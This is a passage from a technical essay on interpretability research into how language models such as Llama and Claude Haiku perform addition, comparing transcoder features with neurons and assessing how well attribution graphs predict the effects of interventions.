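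Shabalin and Piotrowski matched each feature to a neuron by comparing the directions in which the two write. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neuron averaged around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In the wide Llama Scope transcoder, 63 of the 87 features scored above 0.7. The features' operand plots also resembled those of their matched neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78. On ordinary text, a neuron's activity predicted well when its feature would be active. Given a random token where the feature is active and another where it isn't, a typical neuron's activity ranks the two correctly about 92% of the time.

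The other 24 features were less closely related to any neuron, and the same figure for them was about 69%. Only 10 of them were active on addition problems. Their operand plots had some periodic structure but did not match any single neuron, although a weighted sum of all 28 neurons could predict them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then removed neurons or features from the wide transcoder's list and measured accuracy on addition:

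| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 well-matched features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

The neuron figures differ slightly from those of Feucht and colleagues, perhaps because the two teams used slightly different sets of problems. Reversing the 63 well-matched features (a steering factor of −1) lowered accuracy further, to 43.7%. Steering the other 24 features by a factor of −3 still had no noticeable effect.

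Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the features that match neurons are the ones that matter for addition and that the other 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. The second conclusion is harder to accept. If the 24 features did nothing, removing them along with the 63 should have left accuracy near 75%, not at 30.6%. (The paper's main text attributes the 30.6% to the well-matched features, but its more detailed appendix gives that figure for all 87.)

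The 24 features may carry part of the signal that the neurons produce, which would reconcile these numbers. Suppose Llama has 10 units of a signal and needs 4 to add correctly. If the 63 features carry 5 units and the 24 carry 3, removing either group leaves enough, but removing both leaves only 2. The 24 features could then carry part of the neurons' real output even if they are artefacts, meaning that no component of Llama corresponds to them. A researcher who tested such features one group at a time would wrongly dismiss them.

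Even so, most of the addition features in this layer correspond to something that exists without a transcoder, and removing all 87 does nearly as much harm as removing the neurons. The result may not carry over to Haiku, because its graphs come from a cross-layer transcoder, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its _6 + _9 feature also matches a neuron. In a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders for other models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it tends to resemble any neuron.

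### Changing one digit at a time

These ablations measure how often Llama is wrong, but the traced circuit also predicts which digit should be wrong. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested predictions about single digits in numbers up to 999, again without a transcoder. They used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all write a three-digit answer as one token, so changing one digit means choosing a different token.

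They first looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position. For example, a units neuron should respond similarly to 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211, because each adds 7 and 1 in the units. They scored every neuron on how well it separates such groups of problems and kept those above a threshold, which gave one set each for the units, tens and hundreds.

The intervention copied the activity of one set of neurons from a source problem into a base problem. For example, if the base is 347+231 = 578 and the source is 261+512 = 773, copying the units neurons should give 573, with the last digit from the source and the first two from the base. None of the main problems involved a carry. For addition, the table shows the average rise in the probability of the intended answer, in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the share of problems on which the model switched to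 that answer.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30.9 (51%) | 22.8 (33%) | 45.6 (68.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.2 (24%) | 17.7 (15%) | 29.7 (33.5%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27.8 (44%) | 42.6 (54%) | 37.4 (51.5%) |

In every case, the intended answer gained more than any other combination of digits from the two results. The models therefore seem able to change one digit while keeping the others, as Haiku did when it answered 98 and 91. In this experiment, though, the experimenters also predicted the new digit.

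The effect is less specific than the table suggests. In the units test on Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 78.9 points and the intended one gained 30.9. The other combinations of base and source digits together gained about 18. The remaining points, roughly 30, went to answers that do not combine the two results, so the intervention must also have caused some general damage. This is unsurprising given its size. In the 8B model, about 60% of the neurons in each layer that Baeumel and colleagues studied belonged to one of the digit sets, compared with 0.2% of one layer for the addition neurons. They also reported each result at the threshold that worked best.

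A smaller experiment on Llama 3 8B comes close to the carry test proposed earlier for Haiku. Baeumel and colleagues again used 347+231 = 578 as the base, but took the units neurons from 347+415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The answer should become 582 if those neurons also pass on the carry, or 572 if they control only the last digit. On 200 such problems, answers without the carry gained much more probability than answers with it. This agrees with the Haiku graph, in which the ones-digit path has no influence on the tens digit. The result doesn't show whether Llama gets the tens from a rough estimate of the total, as Haiku's graph implies, or works out the carry somewhere else. Baeumel and colleagues favour the second explanation.

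### Heuristics and clocks

Two other accounts of addition came from work without transcoders. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules held in individual neurons. They studied Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In the 8B model, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to explain most correct answers.

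Nikankin and colleagues drew an operand plot for each important neuron and compared it with a list of simple rules, such as "the result is between 150 and 180". They counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that most activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covers. They labeled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way.

Many of these neurons resemble the features in Haiku's graph. Some respond to one operand and pass information to later layers, as operand features do. Others respond to a combination of both operands and directly promote matching answers, as lookup-table features do through their direct arrows. But Nikankin and colleagues describe the bag as unordered, with many rules that each add a little to the right answer's score. The Haiku graph is sequential, with lookup-table features feeding sum features before the model answers.

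Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a more unified procedure in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent each number a as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The point's nine coordinates are a itself and, for each period T, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a problem with the wrong first operand and replacing the residual stream at that operand with the helix version of the right one. In the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. The model's own vector for the right operand raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of the information GPT-J uses about the operand.

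Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating around these circles, like the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees (6 × 36) and 59 at 324 degrees (9 × 36). The two angles add to 540 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 180 degrees, the position of 5. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two operands to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs read the answer from it. The 28 neurons in Llama show the middle step in more detail.

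The circle with period 10 carries the same information as "sum = _5" and the other last-digit features. The straight line and the largest circle carry the rough size, as the magnitude features do. An earlier study, *Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, describes a similar division between slow waves that approximate the size of the answer and fast waves that determine properties such as parity. It attributes the fast waves mainly to attention layers, whereas both pathways in the Haiku graph are made up of features that stand in for MLPs.

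Ameisen and colleagues found some features in Haiku that are not waves. A feature for sums that start with 9 is active across a block of neighbouring totals and cuts off abruptly at the edges. A feature for totals ending in 95 is active at one total in every hundred. No single circle describes either feature well, and the clock account does not require a unit that represents 95.

The two descriptions may still be compatible, because a feature can combine several circles and apply a threshold. Suppose a feature adds six cosines with equal weights, one for each period in Llama, and every cosine is at its peak of 1 when the total is 95. The feature scores 6 at 95, 3.5 at the next-highest totals, such as 75 and 115, and about 3.1 at 94 and 96. With a threshold of 5, it is active only at 95 and at 195, where all six circles return to the same position. Haiku's features for particular totals could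 therefore read positions from circles like those in Llama, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Shared variables do not settle the arrows

These methods find many of the same variables (last digit, parity, rough size and sum) in several models, so the addition features are less likely to be products of the transcoder alone. But any model that adds correctly has to represent the answer's last digit and size, whether it uses lookup tables, rotations around a circle or the method taught in school. Agreement about the variables is therefore weak evidence about how they are connected. For example, the variables Nikankin and colleagues describe are similar to those in the Haiku graph, but the two accounts differ on whether the variables form a sequence.

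The neuron studies support some of the circuit's broad arrows. In Llama, the last token holds information about the operands before the layer 18 MLP and the sum immediately after it, so that MLP evidently computes the sum. The carry test supports the absence of an arrow from the last digit to the tens.

The arrow from lookup-table features to sum features is more doubtful in Llama. The earlier argument for a middle step assumed that a feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. A neuron in Llama instead multiplies two readings of its input, and this is enough to combine two operands on a circle. If x and y are the operands' angles, then

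cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

One neuron could supply the first product and another the second, and the MLP would complete the sum's position as soon as it added their outputs. Real neurons only approximate this multiplication. A transcoder feature cannot multiply, so a graph of Llama might show lookup-table features in layer 18 and sum features in a later layer. The later features would detect a sum that Llama had already computed, so the arrow to them would not represent a step in computing it.

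Llama also seems to partly mix the two operands of plain addition before layer 18's MLP. Just before that MLP, Feucht and colleagues could replace one operand without disturbing the other in only about 60% of plain addition cases, compared with over 95% for questions about months, weekdays and hours. A graph that shows the operands of plain addition as separate inputs at this point would oversimplify the computation.

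Shabalin and Piotrowski compared connections as well as variables, using attribution graphs drawn from transcoder features and from neurons for the same model. Many of the features had a counterpart among the neurons with similar connections. But both kinds of graph rely on the same linear approximation, so a connection could appear in both and still fail to predict the effect of an intervention.

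Testing an arrow with neurons would take two interventions. On 36+59, a researcher could first replace the activity of the 28 neurons with their activity on 34+59, which should change Llama's answer from 95 to 93. They could then repeat the replacement while holding the later neurons that match sum features at their original values. If the answer went back to 95, the change to 93 would depend on those later neurons passing on the new sum. If it stayed at 93, the new sum would be reaching the output by another route, and the arrows through the sum features would matter less than the graph implies. Kantamneni and Tegmark separated direct from indirect effects in this way for whole layers and attention heads in GPT-J, but that is too coarse to check an arrow between two particular features.

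## How often interventions match the graph

No one seems to have published a success rate for interventions on a traced addition circuit. The closest measurements compare the numbers in a graph with the effects of interventions on many features at once. Agreement is good overall, but most of these measurements don't distinguish increases from decreases, and none scores a predicted digit.

### Influence scores and ablations

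An arrow in the graph covers only the direct effect of one feature on another. To measure the effect through all routes, Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence score. They take the absolute value of every edge weight (or set negative ones to zero), then divide the weights of the arrows into each node by their total, so that the incoming shares add up to 1. The influence along a path is the product of its shares, and the total influence is the sum over all paths. If A is the matrix of shares and I the identity matrix, the total influences are

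B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers the two-step paths, A³ the three-step paths, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that _6 + _9 supplies 75% of the input to "sum = _5", and that "ends in 6" supplies half of the input to _6 + _9. If there is no other route, the influence of "ends in 6" on "sum = _5" is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. This is not a forecast that removing "ends in 6" will lower "sum = _5" by 37.5%. Influence scores can only be compared with one another, so researchers test them with correlations.

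Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether a feature's influence predicts its effect on the output. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the new output probabilities and the original ones. They compared three predictors of this effect: the feature's influence on the output, the weight of its direct arrow to the output, and its activation. Influence was the best predictor, followed by the direct arrow's weight and then activation. Since the direct arrow leaves out every path through other features, this result suggests that the longer paths in a graph carry information about the model.

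KL divergence measures how much the output changed, but not what it changed to. An ablation that turned 95 into 98 could have the same KL divergence as one that turned it into 12.

The second test covered pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues again removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the activations of later features. They used constrained patching from the removed feature's layer, i, to layer i+2. They measured each effect as the absolute change in the later feature's activation divided by its original activation. The average Spearman correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72.

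A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. As a rough guide to 0.72, someone using the graph to guess which of two randomly chosen measured effects is larger would be right about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, if the data follow a bell-shaped pattern after rescaling.

In the three examples that Ameisen and colleagues plot, few pairs combine a large influence with no effect, or a small influence with a large effect. They suggest that the match could fail if parts of the model that were inactive before the ablation respond to it and dampen its effect.

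Some of the agreement is nearly guaranteed, as with the single arrows discussed earlier. Because MLP outputs are fixed from layer i to layer i+2, no MLP can respond to the ablation before layer i+3. The ablation can therefore reach features up to that layer only through direct, linear routes. The 0.72 combines these pairs with more distant ones, where the underlying model's response matters and where Ameisen and colleagues found prediction much harder.

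The choice of layers can also make the graph look worse than it is. The ablation does not remove what a cross-layer feature writes beyond layer i+2, so an arrow that depends on those contributions would seem too strong even if it were correct. For both reasons, 0.72 is not a clean measure of how well chains of features hold in the underlying model.

### What a rank correlation leaves out

In the invented example below, a researcher removes "ends in 6" from two different models that have the same graph.

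| Later feature | Influence in the graph | Change in the first model | Change in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| _6 + _9 | 0.50 | −90% | −9% |
| "Sum = _5" | 0.38 | −60% | +6% |
| "Near 92" | 0.02 | −3% | +1% |

The Spearman correlation is 1 for both models, because the order of the absolute changes matches the order of the influences. But only the first model behaves as the circuit implies. In the second, the ones-digit path hardly changes, "sum = _5" rises when it should fall, and the answer would probably still be 95.

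The correlation also gives every pair of features equal weight. A graph can contain thousands of pairs, while the path from "ends in 6" to the last digit has only a few arrows. If intervention results didn't match those arrows but matched the rest of the graph, the correlation would hardly change. Ameisen and colleagues do not give a separate figure for arithmetic, so the correlation for addition may be higher or lower than 0.72.

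### Later measurements

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tested the signs of arrows as well as their strengths. The sign test covered 36,000 interventions on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, with three kinds of sparse autoencoder. Each intervention added a unit vector along a feature's decoder direction at every token in one turn of a conversation. The target's pre-activation changed in the direction given by the arrow's sign in almost 100% of cases overall, and in at least 95% on every graph.

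This is reassuring about the direction of strong arrows, but the test is fairly easy. It used only the strongest arrows in each graph. The arrow weights come from the slope of the model's response at its original state, and a small push is likely to follow that slope. Reversing a feature, as in the addition experiments, can be a much larger change.

The closest repeat of the 0.72 measurement used an image generation model. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained per-layer transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, which turns a text prompt into a picture by removing noise in several steps. They studied the part of the model that processes text and image information in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. They tested 86 attribution graphs, each explaining the activity of one feature.

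In each graph, Mazur and colleagues took the 30 features with the most influence on the others, removed them one at a time from the original model and measured the change in the other 29. This gives 870 ordered pairs per graph. At most half of these pairs can show an effect, since a later feature cannot influence an earlier one. They dropped pairs where both the prediction and the effect were practically zero. They report Spearman correlations and also Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the values follow a straight line.

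| Feature explained by the graph | Graphs | Spearman, mean (range) | Pearson, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the image stream | 51 | 0.676 (0.346 to 0.895) | 0.769 (0.610 to 0.910) |
| In the text stream | 35 | 0.545 (0.323 to 0.730) | 0.744 (0.368 to 0.931) |

The Pearson figures are higher because a few pairs with large influence dominate them, and the graphs predict those pairs well. The graphs are less reliable for pairs with low or middling influence, where two pairs with almost the same prediction can have effects that differ by a factor of ten or more.

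Mazur and colleagues consider their image-stream result comparable to the 0.72, though the tests differ in more than the type of model. They removed a feature at one position in one layer and let everything afterwards respond, including attention, whereas Ameisen and colleagues held later MLPs fixed. Mazur and colleagues also measured changes in pre-activation without dividing by the original value. They used only the 30 most influential features, which narrows the range of predictions and tends to lower a correlation. The graphs could therefore be equally good even if this test gives a slightly lower figure.

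The ranges in the table matter as much as the means. By the same rough conversion as before, a correlation of 0.323 means that the graph orders two effects correctly about 61% of the time. Even with an average such as 0.72, the graphs for some prompts could be nearly this weak, so a good average doesn't remove the need to test the particular graph one wants to rely on.

*DifFRACT* gives success rates for specific predictions, which the arithmetic studies lack. Using the graph for a baseball bat, Mazur and colleagues picked out features for the bat and features for related things, such as gloves. They expected suppressing the related features to leave the object's shape but remove what made it recognisable. This happened in 87.5% of 48 generated images, compared with 27.1% when they suppressed the bat's own features. In another experiment, they turned a dog into a cat in 36.1% of 36 images.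 People who did not know which intervention had produced an image judged the results. The gap between 87.5% and 36.1% suggests that no single match rate would apply to every prediction drawn from a graph.

The later studies test parts of the addition circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses 10,000 addition problems on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with operands from 0 to 99, the same range as for Haiku. It identifies neurons for the sum's last digit, its tens digit and its remainder after division by numbers such as 2. It does not list lookup tables, which the Haiku swap relied on, among the addition features.

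*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* removes addition features and tests many problems, but measures only lost accuracy. Baeumel and colleagues scored exact answers after swapping the neurons for one digit, so their study is the nearest precedent for a match rate on the last digit. But they swapped large sets of neurons rather than features from a traced graph. No one seems to have published a repeat of the _6 + _9 swap on a newer model.

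### Why the arithmetic results give no rate

Ameisen and colleagues write that "the degree of validation we have provided is very coarse". They usually changed several features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction.

There are also very few arithmetic tests. Only the *Polymer* swap replaced one lookup-table feature with another to get a particular digit. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate, even one as low as 5%.

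An intervention can also fail when the graph is right but a hand-made supernode is missing features. Even if researchers choose the groups beforehand, as Lindsey and colleagues did, the success rate would partly measure how well they grouped the features.

Choosing the end layer after seeing the results can make a success more likely. Suppose an intervention has a 10% chance of producing the predicted digit by luck at each end layer. If a researcher tries ten end layers and counts a success at any of them, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real increase would be smaller, because neighbouring layers tend to give similar results. Ameisen and colleagues typically chose the layer with the largest effect rather than the one that best matched a predicted digit, but this also biases the results towards agreement with the graph.

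Reported success rates also depend on which examples researchers publish. Lindsey and colleagues present prompts on which their method worked, so the success rate among their examples is weak evidence of the rate across all prompts. To limit this problem, Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. This still selects for graphs that people can understand.

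### A study on the 10,000-problem grid

Addition would be a good subject for measuring a proper success rate because there are thousands of problems and each swap has a specific predicted digit. The experimenter would need to choose features by a fixed rule and apply the same intervention to many problems.

Hanna and Ameisen used this approach to study the choice between "a" and "an". Their program counted a feature as a planned-word feature if it was active at the last token and either it directly promoted the planned word (or the beginning of it) or the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. The program found much the same features as a manual search. They then removed the features on all the examples a model got right and amplified them on all the examples it got wrong.

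For addition, the rule could use the operand plot. For instance, a feature could count as _6 + _9 if at least 90% of its total activation on the grid falls on the 200 problems that pair a final 6 with a final 9. The study could then go as follows:

1. Split the 10,000 problems at random into a practice half and a test half. Use only the practice half to choose the features, the range of layers and the steering factors.
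2. Draw problems at random from the test half, keeping those that the model answers correctly and on which a lookup-table feature for the right digits is active.
3. For each problem, draw a new last digit at random from the nine wrong ones. Then draw a lookup-table feature whose digits add up to it.
4. Set the original feature to −1 times its value and inject the new one at its average activation on problems that meet its condition. Use the same rule for the layers every time.
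5. Count a success if the model's most likely answer ends in the new digit. Count an unchanged answer as a failure.
6. Repeat the test with random features in place of the injected ones.

Drawing the new digit at random keeps the chance rate low, even if the damaged model outputs some digits more often than others. When Lindsey and colleagues only suppressed _6 + _9 in the *Polymer* citation, Haiku's most likely answer was 1997. A researcher aiming for a 7 would have counted this as a success without injecting anything. With a random target, an intervention unrelated to the target has at most a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) of matching it.

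If an intervention failed to change the answer, it may have been too weak, or the model may have had another route to the last digit. If the answers scattered over many digits, the suppression probably worked but later layers did not use the injected feature as expected. If one feature kept producing the same wrong digit, its label might be wrong. The researcher could also record the tens digit to check the magnitude paths, and the matching sum feature to check whether the change passed through it.

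The transcoder may not have a suitable feature for every pair of digits, and in Llama, lookup tables may not even be the right description of the computation. The study should therefore report how many of the 55 unordered digit pairs it could test. A 90% success rate on ten pairs would support a much narrower claim than the same rate on all 55.

The number of trials depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a true success rate p and a margin of error E, at 95% confidence, the usual formula is

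n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

If the true rate is 80%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 246 independent trials (n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025).

| True success rate | Trials for a margin of 5 points | Trials for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 97 |
| 80% | 246 | 62 |
| 90% | 139 | 35 |

Since nobody knows beforehand how often the swaps work, 385 trials would be the safe choice for estimating that rate. Far fewer would be enough to show that the swaps work better than chance. If the chance rate is one in nine, four successes in four attempts would happen by luck only one time in 6,561.

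### Problems that share a feature

The formula assumes independent trials, but 36+59, 16+29 and 86+49 all use the same lookup-table entry, _6 + _9. If the transcoder captures only part of what the model writes for this pair of digits, suppression may fail on all three for the same reason. Testing the swap on all 199 other problems with a final 6 and a final 9 would still test only that entry.

If the researcher draws 246 problems at random from all the eligible ones, their success rate estimates the rate for all eligible problems in that model to within about 5 points. It estimates less precisely how often lookup-table features in general do what their labels imply, because there are only 55 digit pairs.

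Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials per digit pair, and r measures how similar the outcomes are within a pair. If r is 0, sharing a pair makes no difference, and if r is 1, all trials with the same pair succeed or fail together. The table assumes a success rate of 80%, an r of 0.5 and trials spread evenly over the 55 pairs.

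| Trials | Trials per pair | Effective trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 4.5 | 90 | 8.3 points |
| 1,000 | 18 | 104 | 7.7 points |
| 10,000 | 182 | 109 | 7.5 points |

Even running the whole grid would barely improve the estimate. With 55 pairs and an r of 0.5, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 55 / 0.5 = 110. The real limit may be lower, because the injected features also repeat across trials.

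Getting past this limit requires testing more features, which means testing more models. If three models each had lookup-table features for all 55 pairs, about 480 problems in total would give 246 effective trials, provided that a pair that fails in one model is no more likely to fail in the others. The researcher should also report the success rate for each digit pair, because an overall rate of 80% could mean that every swap works on most problems, or that 44 of the pairs always work and the other 11 never do.

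## When the replacement model and the underlying model disagree

A success rate would not show why some swaps failed. Some fail because of the intervention itself, for instance because a supernode left out features. Others fail because an attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and Haiku can respond differently from that model when features are changed.

### Measuring the disagreement

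Ameisen and colleagues compared how the underlying model and the local replacement model respond to the same change at one token position. They recorded each model's activations at every later layer, with and without the change, and subtracted the clean run from the perturbed run to isolate the effect. The clean runs are identical, so any difference between the two effects comes from how the models respond.

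Write d for the change in the underlying model and d̂ for the change in the local replacement model. Two standard measures compare them:

cosine similarity = (d · d̂) / (‖d‖ ‖d̂‖)

normalised squared error = ‖d̂ − d‖² / ‖d‖²

The cosine looks only at direction, while the squared error also counts differences in size. One layer after the perturbation, the cosine was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. These figures fit together. If the two changes have the same length, a cosine of 0.8 gives an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. So one layer on, the replacement model's response may be about the right size but point some 37 degrees away from the true one. (Both figures are averages, so this is only a rough picture.)

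The disagreement compounds over later layers. The direction of the predicted change gets less accurate gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the effect on its size as potentially catastrophic. For example, if the cosine stayed at 0.8 and the replacement model's change became twice as long as the true one, the error would be 1 + 4 − 3.2 = 1.8, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

Larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect and clearly worse at predicting its size, even though they reconstruct MLP outputs better. Someone who chose a transcoder by reconstruction error alone could end up with one that predicts the effects of interventions less well.

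The result also depends on the kind of perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues tried adding random directions, adding a feature's encoder vector, and changing an earlier feature. They think that changing an earlier feature is closest to normal use, because the model may barely respond to a random direction, and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder vectors. For the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, the cosine similarity in the next layer was roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

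Per-layer transcoders had cosines similar to the CLT's. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLT benefits from its shorter paths because errors have fewer steps over which to build up.

Two other figures describe how well the transcoders imitate the models when nobody perturbs anything:

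| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Each MLP's output and the CLT's version of it | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku |
| Next-token match | The likeliest next token before and after replacing every MLP | 50% for the 18-layer model |
| Cosine of the changes | Direction of the response, one layer after a perturbation | About 0.8 |
| Squared error of the changes | Direction and size of the response, one layer after a perturbation | About 0.4 |

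The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Haiku has a reconstruction error of 0.217. If this is a share of the output's squared length, as is usual, the part the CLT misses is nearly half as long as the output (√0.217 ≈ 0.47). These figures are not specific to arithmetic, and the CLT may do better or worse on addition.

The measures can also conflict. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* built replacement models that keep only each layer's most active neurons and pass the result through a trained linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, these models matched the original's predictions more closely than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to improve reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour.

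Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation results seem hard to reconcile with their successful interventions. For addition, I think most of the tension goes away because the predictions were coarse. They required only that "sum = _5" fall and that "near 92" stay roughly where it was. A prediction that is 37 degrees off can still get both of these right, but it would be a poor guide to whether "sum = _5" falls by 40% or by 80%.

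### What the local replacement model holds fixed

Error nodes are constants in the local replacement model, so interventions don't change them. Suppose one of Haiku's MLPs writes 10 units in favour of a final 5, all 10 depend on the 6 in 36, and the transcoder reconstructs 8 of them. If a researcher suppresses "ends in 6" early on, Haiku loses all 10 units but the local replacement model keeps the 2 in its error node, so Haiku's response is larger than the graph implies. If the researcher instead removes the 8 units directly, by suppressing _6 + _9, Haiku keeps the other 2 and the effect on the answer may look too weak. The same gap in the transcoder can therefore cause errors in opposite directions, depending on where the researcher intervenes.

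Error nodes affect long chains more than short ones. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of a two-step chain and 41% of a four-step chain. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores that reflect this difference. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, so partly explained paths still count toward it. The replacement score counts only paths to the output that start at the prompt instead of at an error node. For one example prompt, the CLT graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while the per-layer graph scored 0.78 and 0.37.

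In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) looked at these scores after changing a model's mechanism. They edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that it would complete a fact differently, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and then drew graphs of the edited model with a CLT trained on the original. On the edited facts, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by only about 0.06 (both medians). Neither score changed much on similar prompts about unedited facts. Friedman and Song conclude that the error nodes absorbed what the CLT could no longer model.

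Error terms make the graph match the edited model's output regardless, so the match would not have revealed the disagreement, but the replacement score did. Researchers should check this score before testing an addition graph, because a low score means that much of the path from the operands to the answer starts at error nodes.

The local replacement model also freezes normalisation. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size. Changing a feature changes that size in the underlying model, but the local replacement model keeps using the recorded value.

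Consider a residual stream with only two signals at the "=" sign, 3 units for the last digit and 4 for the magnitude. The vector's length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and after normalisation the magnitude signal is 4/5 = 0.8. Here is what happens when someone steers the last-digit signal and leaves the magnitude alone:

| Steering factor on the last digit | Length of the vector | Magnitude signal, underlying model | Magnitude signal, local replacement model |
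|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no intervention) | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −5 | 15.5 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

At −5, the magnitude signal loses two thirds of its strength, although no feature connects the two pathways. Someone who saw this in Haiku might report that the last digit feeds the magnitude estimate. A real residual stream has thousands of entries, so a single feature usually changes its length much less, but strong steering of a whole supernode could still have this effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the large errors in response size over several layers.

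Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models, so frozen attention cannot explain any of the perturbation figures. Freezing it matters when the underlying model is free to attend elsewhere. In their example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended there because the word before it was "Aunt".

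A prompt with two sums contains more numbers that the model could attend to by mistake than a bare sum does. To complete "36+59=95, 12+24=", the model has to attend to 12 and 24 and ignore the earlier numbers. If a strong intervention on the token 12 made its representation less like an operand's, attention might shift to 36. The answer would then be wrong because of a change in attention, which the graph does not represent. Comparing runs with frozen and free attention, as suggested earlier, would reveal this.

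### Features that switch on

A graph leaves out inactive features. If an intervention turns one of them on and that feature undoes the intervention's effect, a correct arrow in the graph can look wrong.

For example, suppose a backup feature also promotes answers ending in 5. It receives 1.5 units of input from the operands and −1 from _6 + _9, and its threshold is 1. On 36+59 its pre-activation is 0.5, so it is inactive and does not appear in the graph. Suppressing _6 + _9 raises its pre-activation to 1.5 and turns it on. Haiku still answers 95, and the researcher concludes that _6 + _9 does not matter, even though every arrow in the graph could be correct.

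Anthropic's researchers found a similar arrangement outside arithmetic by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". In Haiku, features for familiar people and questions suppress other features that promote "can't answer". To explain an answer about a familiar person, one has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

Addition makes such comparisons easy. A researcher could list the features that become active after suppressing _6 + _9, then suppress those too. If the answer changes from 95 only after this second step, a backup was preserving it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest generalizing this search to collect all inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active.

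In the perturbation comparison, Ameisen and colleagues let previously inactive features switch on in the local replacement model. But these features may differ from those that switch on in the underlying model, and the drawn graph contains neither set.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

CLT features write to many layers, which keeps graphs short. It also lets the CLT leave out steps that the underlying model takes.

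Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with Denmark. In the per-layer transcoder graph, a seven-step path consists entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces them all with Copenhagen features in layer 1. So far this is a convenient summary of one signal that several layers amplify.

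In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If it occurs in the underlying model, suppressing Denmark in the middle layers should also weaken Copenhagen in later layers, which someone relying on the CLT graph would not expect.

The addition graph could have a similar problem. The direct arrows from _6 + _9 to answers ending in 5 include everything the feature writes at later layers. Some of this output might come from a separate step, in which a later MLP reads the looked-up digit and responds to it. A researcher could check by removing only what _6 + _9 writes at its own layer and seeing whether the later MLPs still write the rest. If they stop, the later output depends on the earlier output, and the graph has merged two steps into one arrow.

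*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that training encourages this kind of merging. It uses a small Boolean network with a known mechanism and finds that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations.

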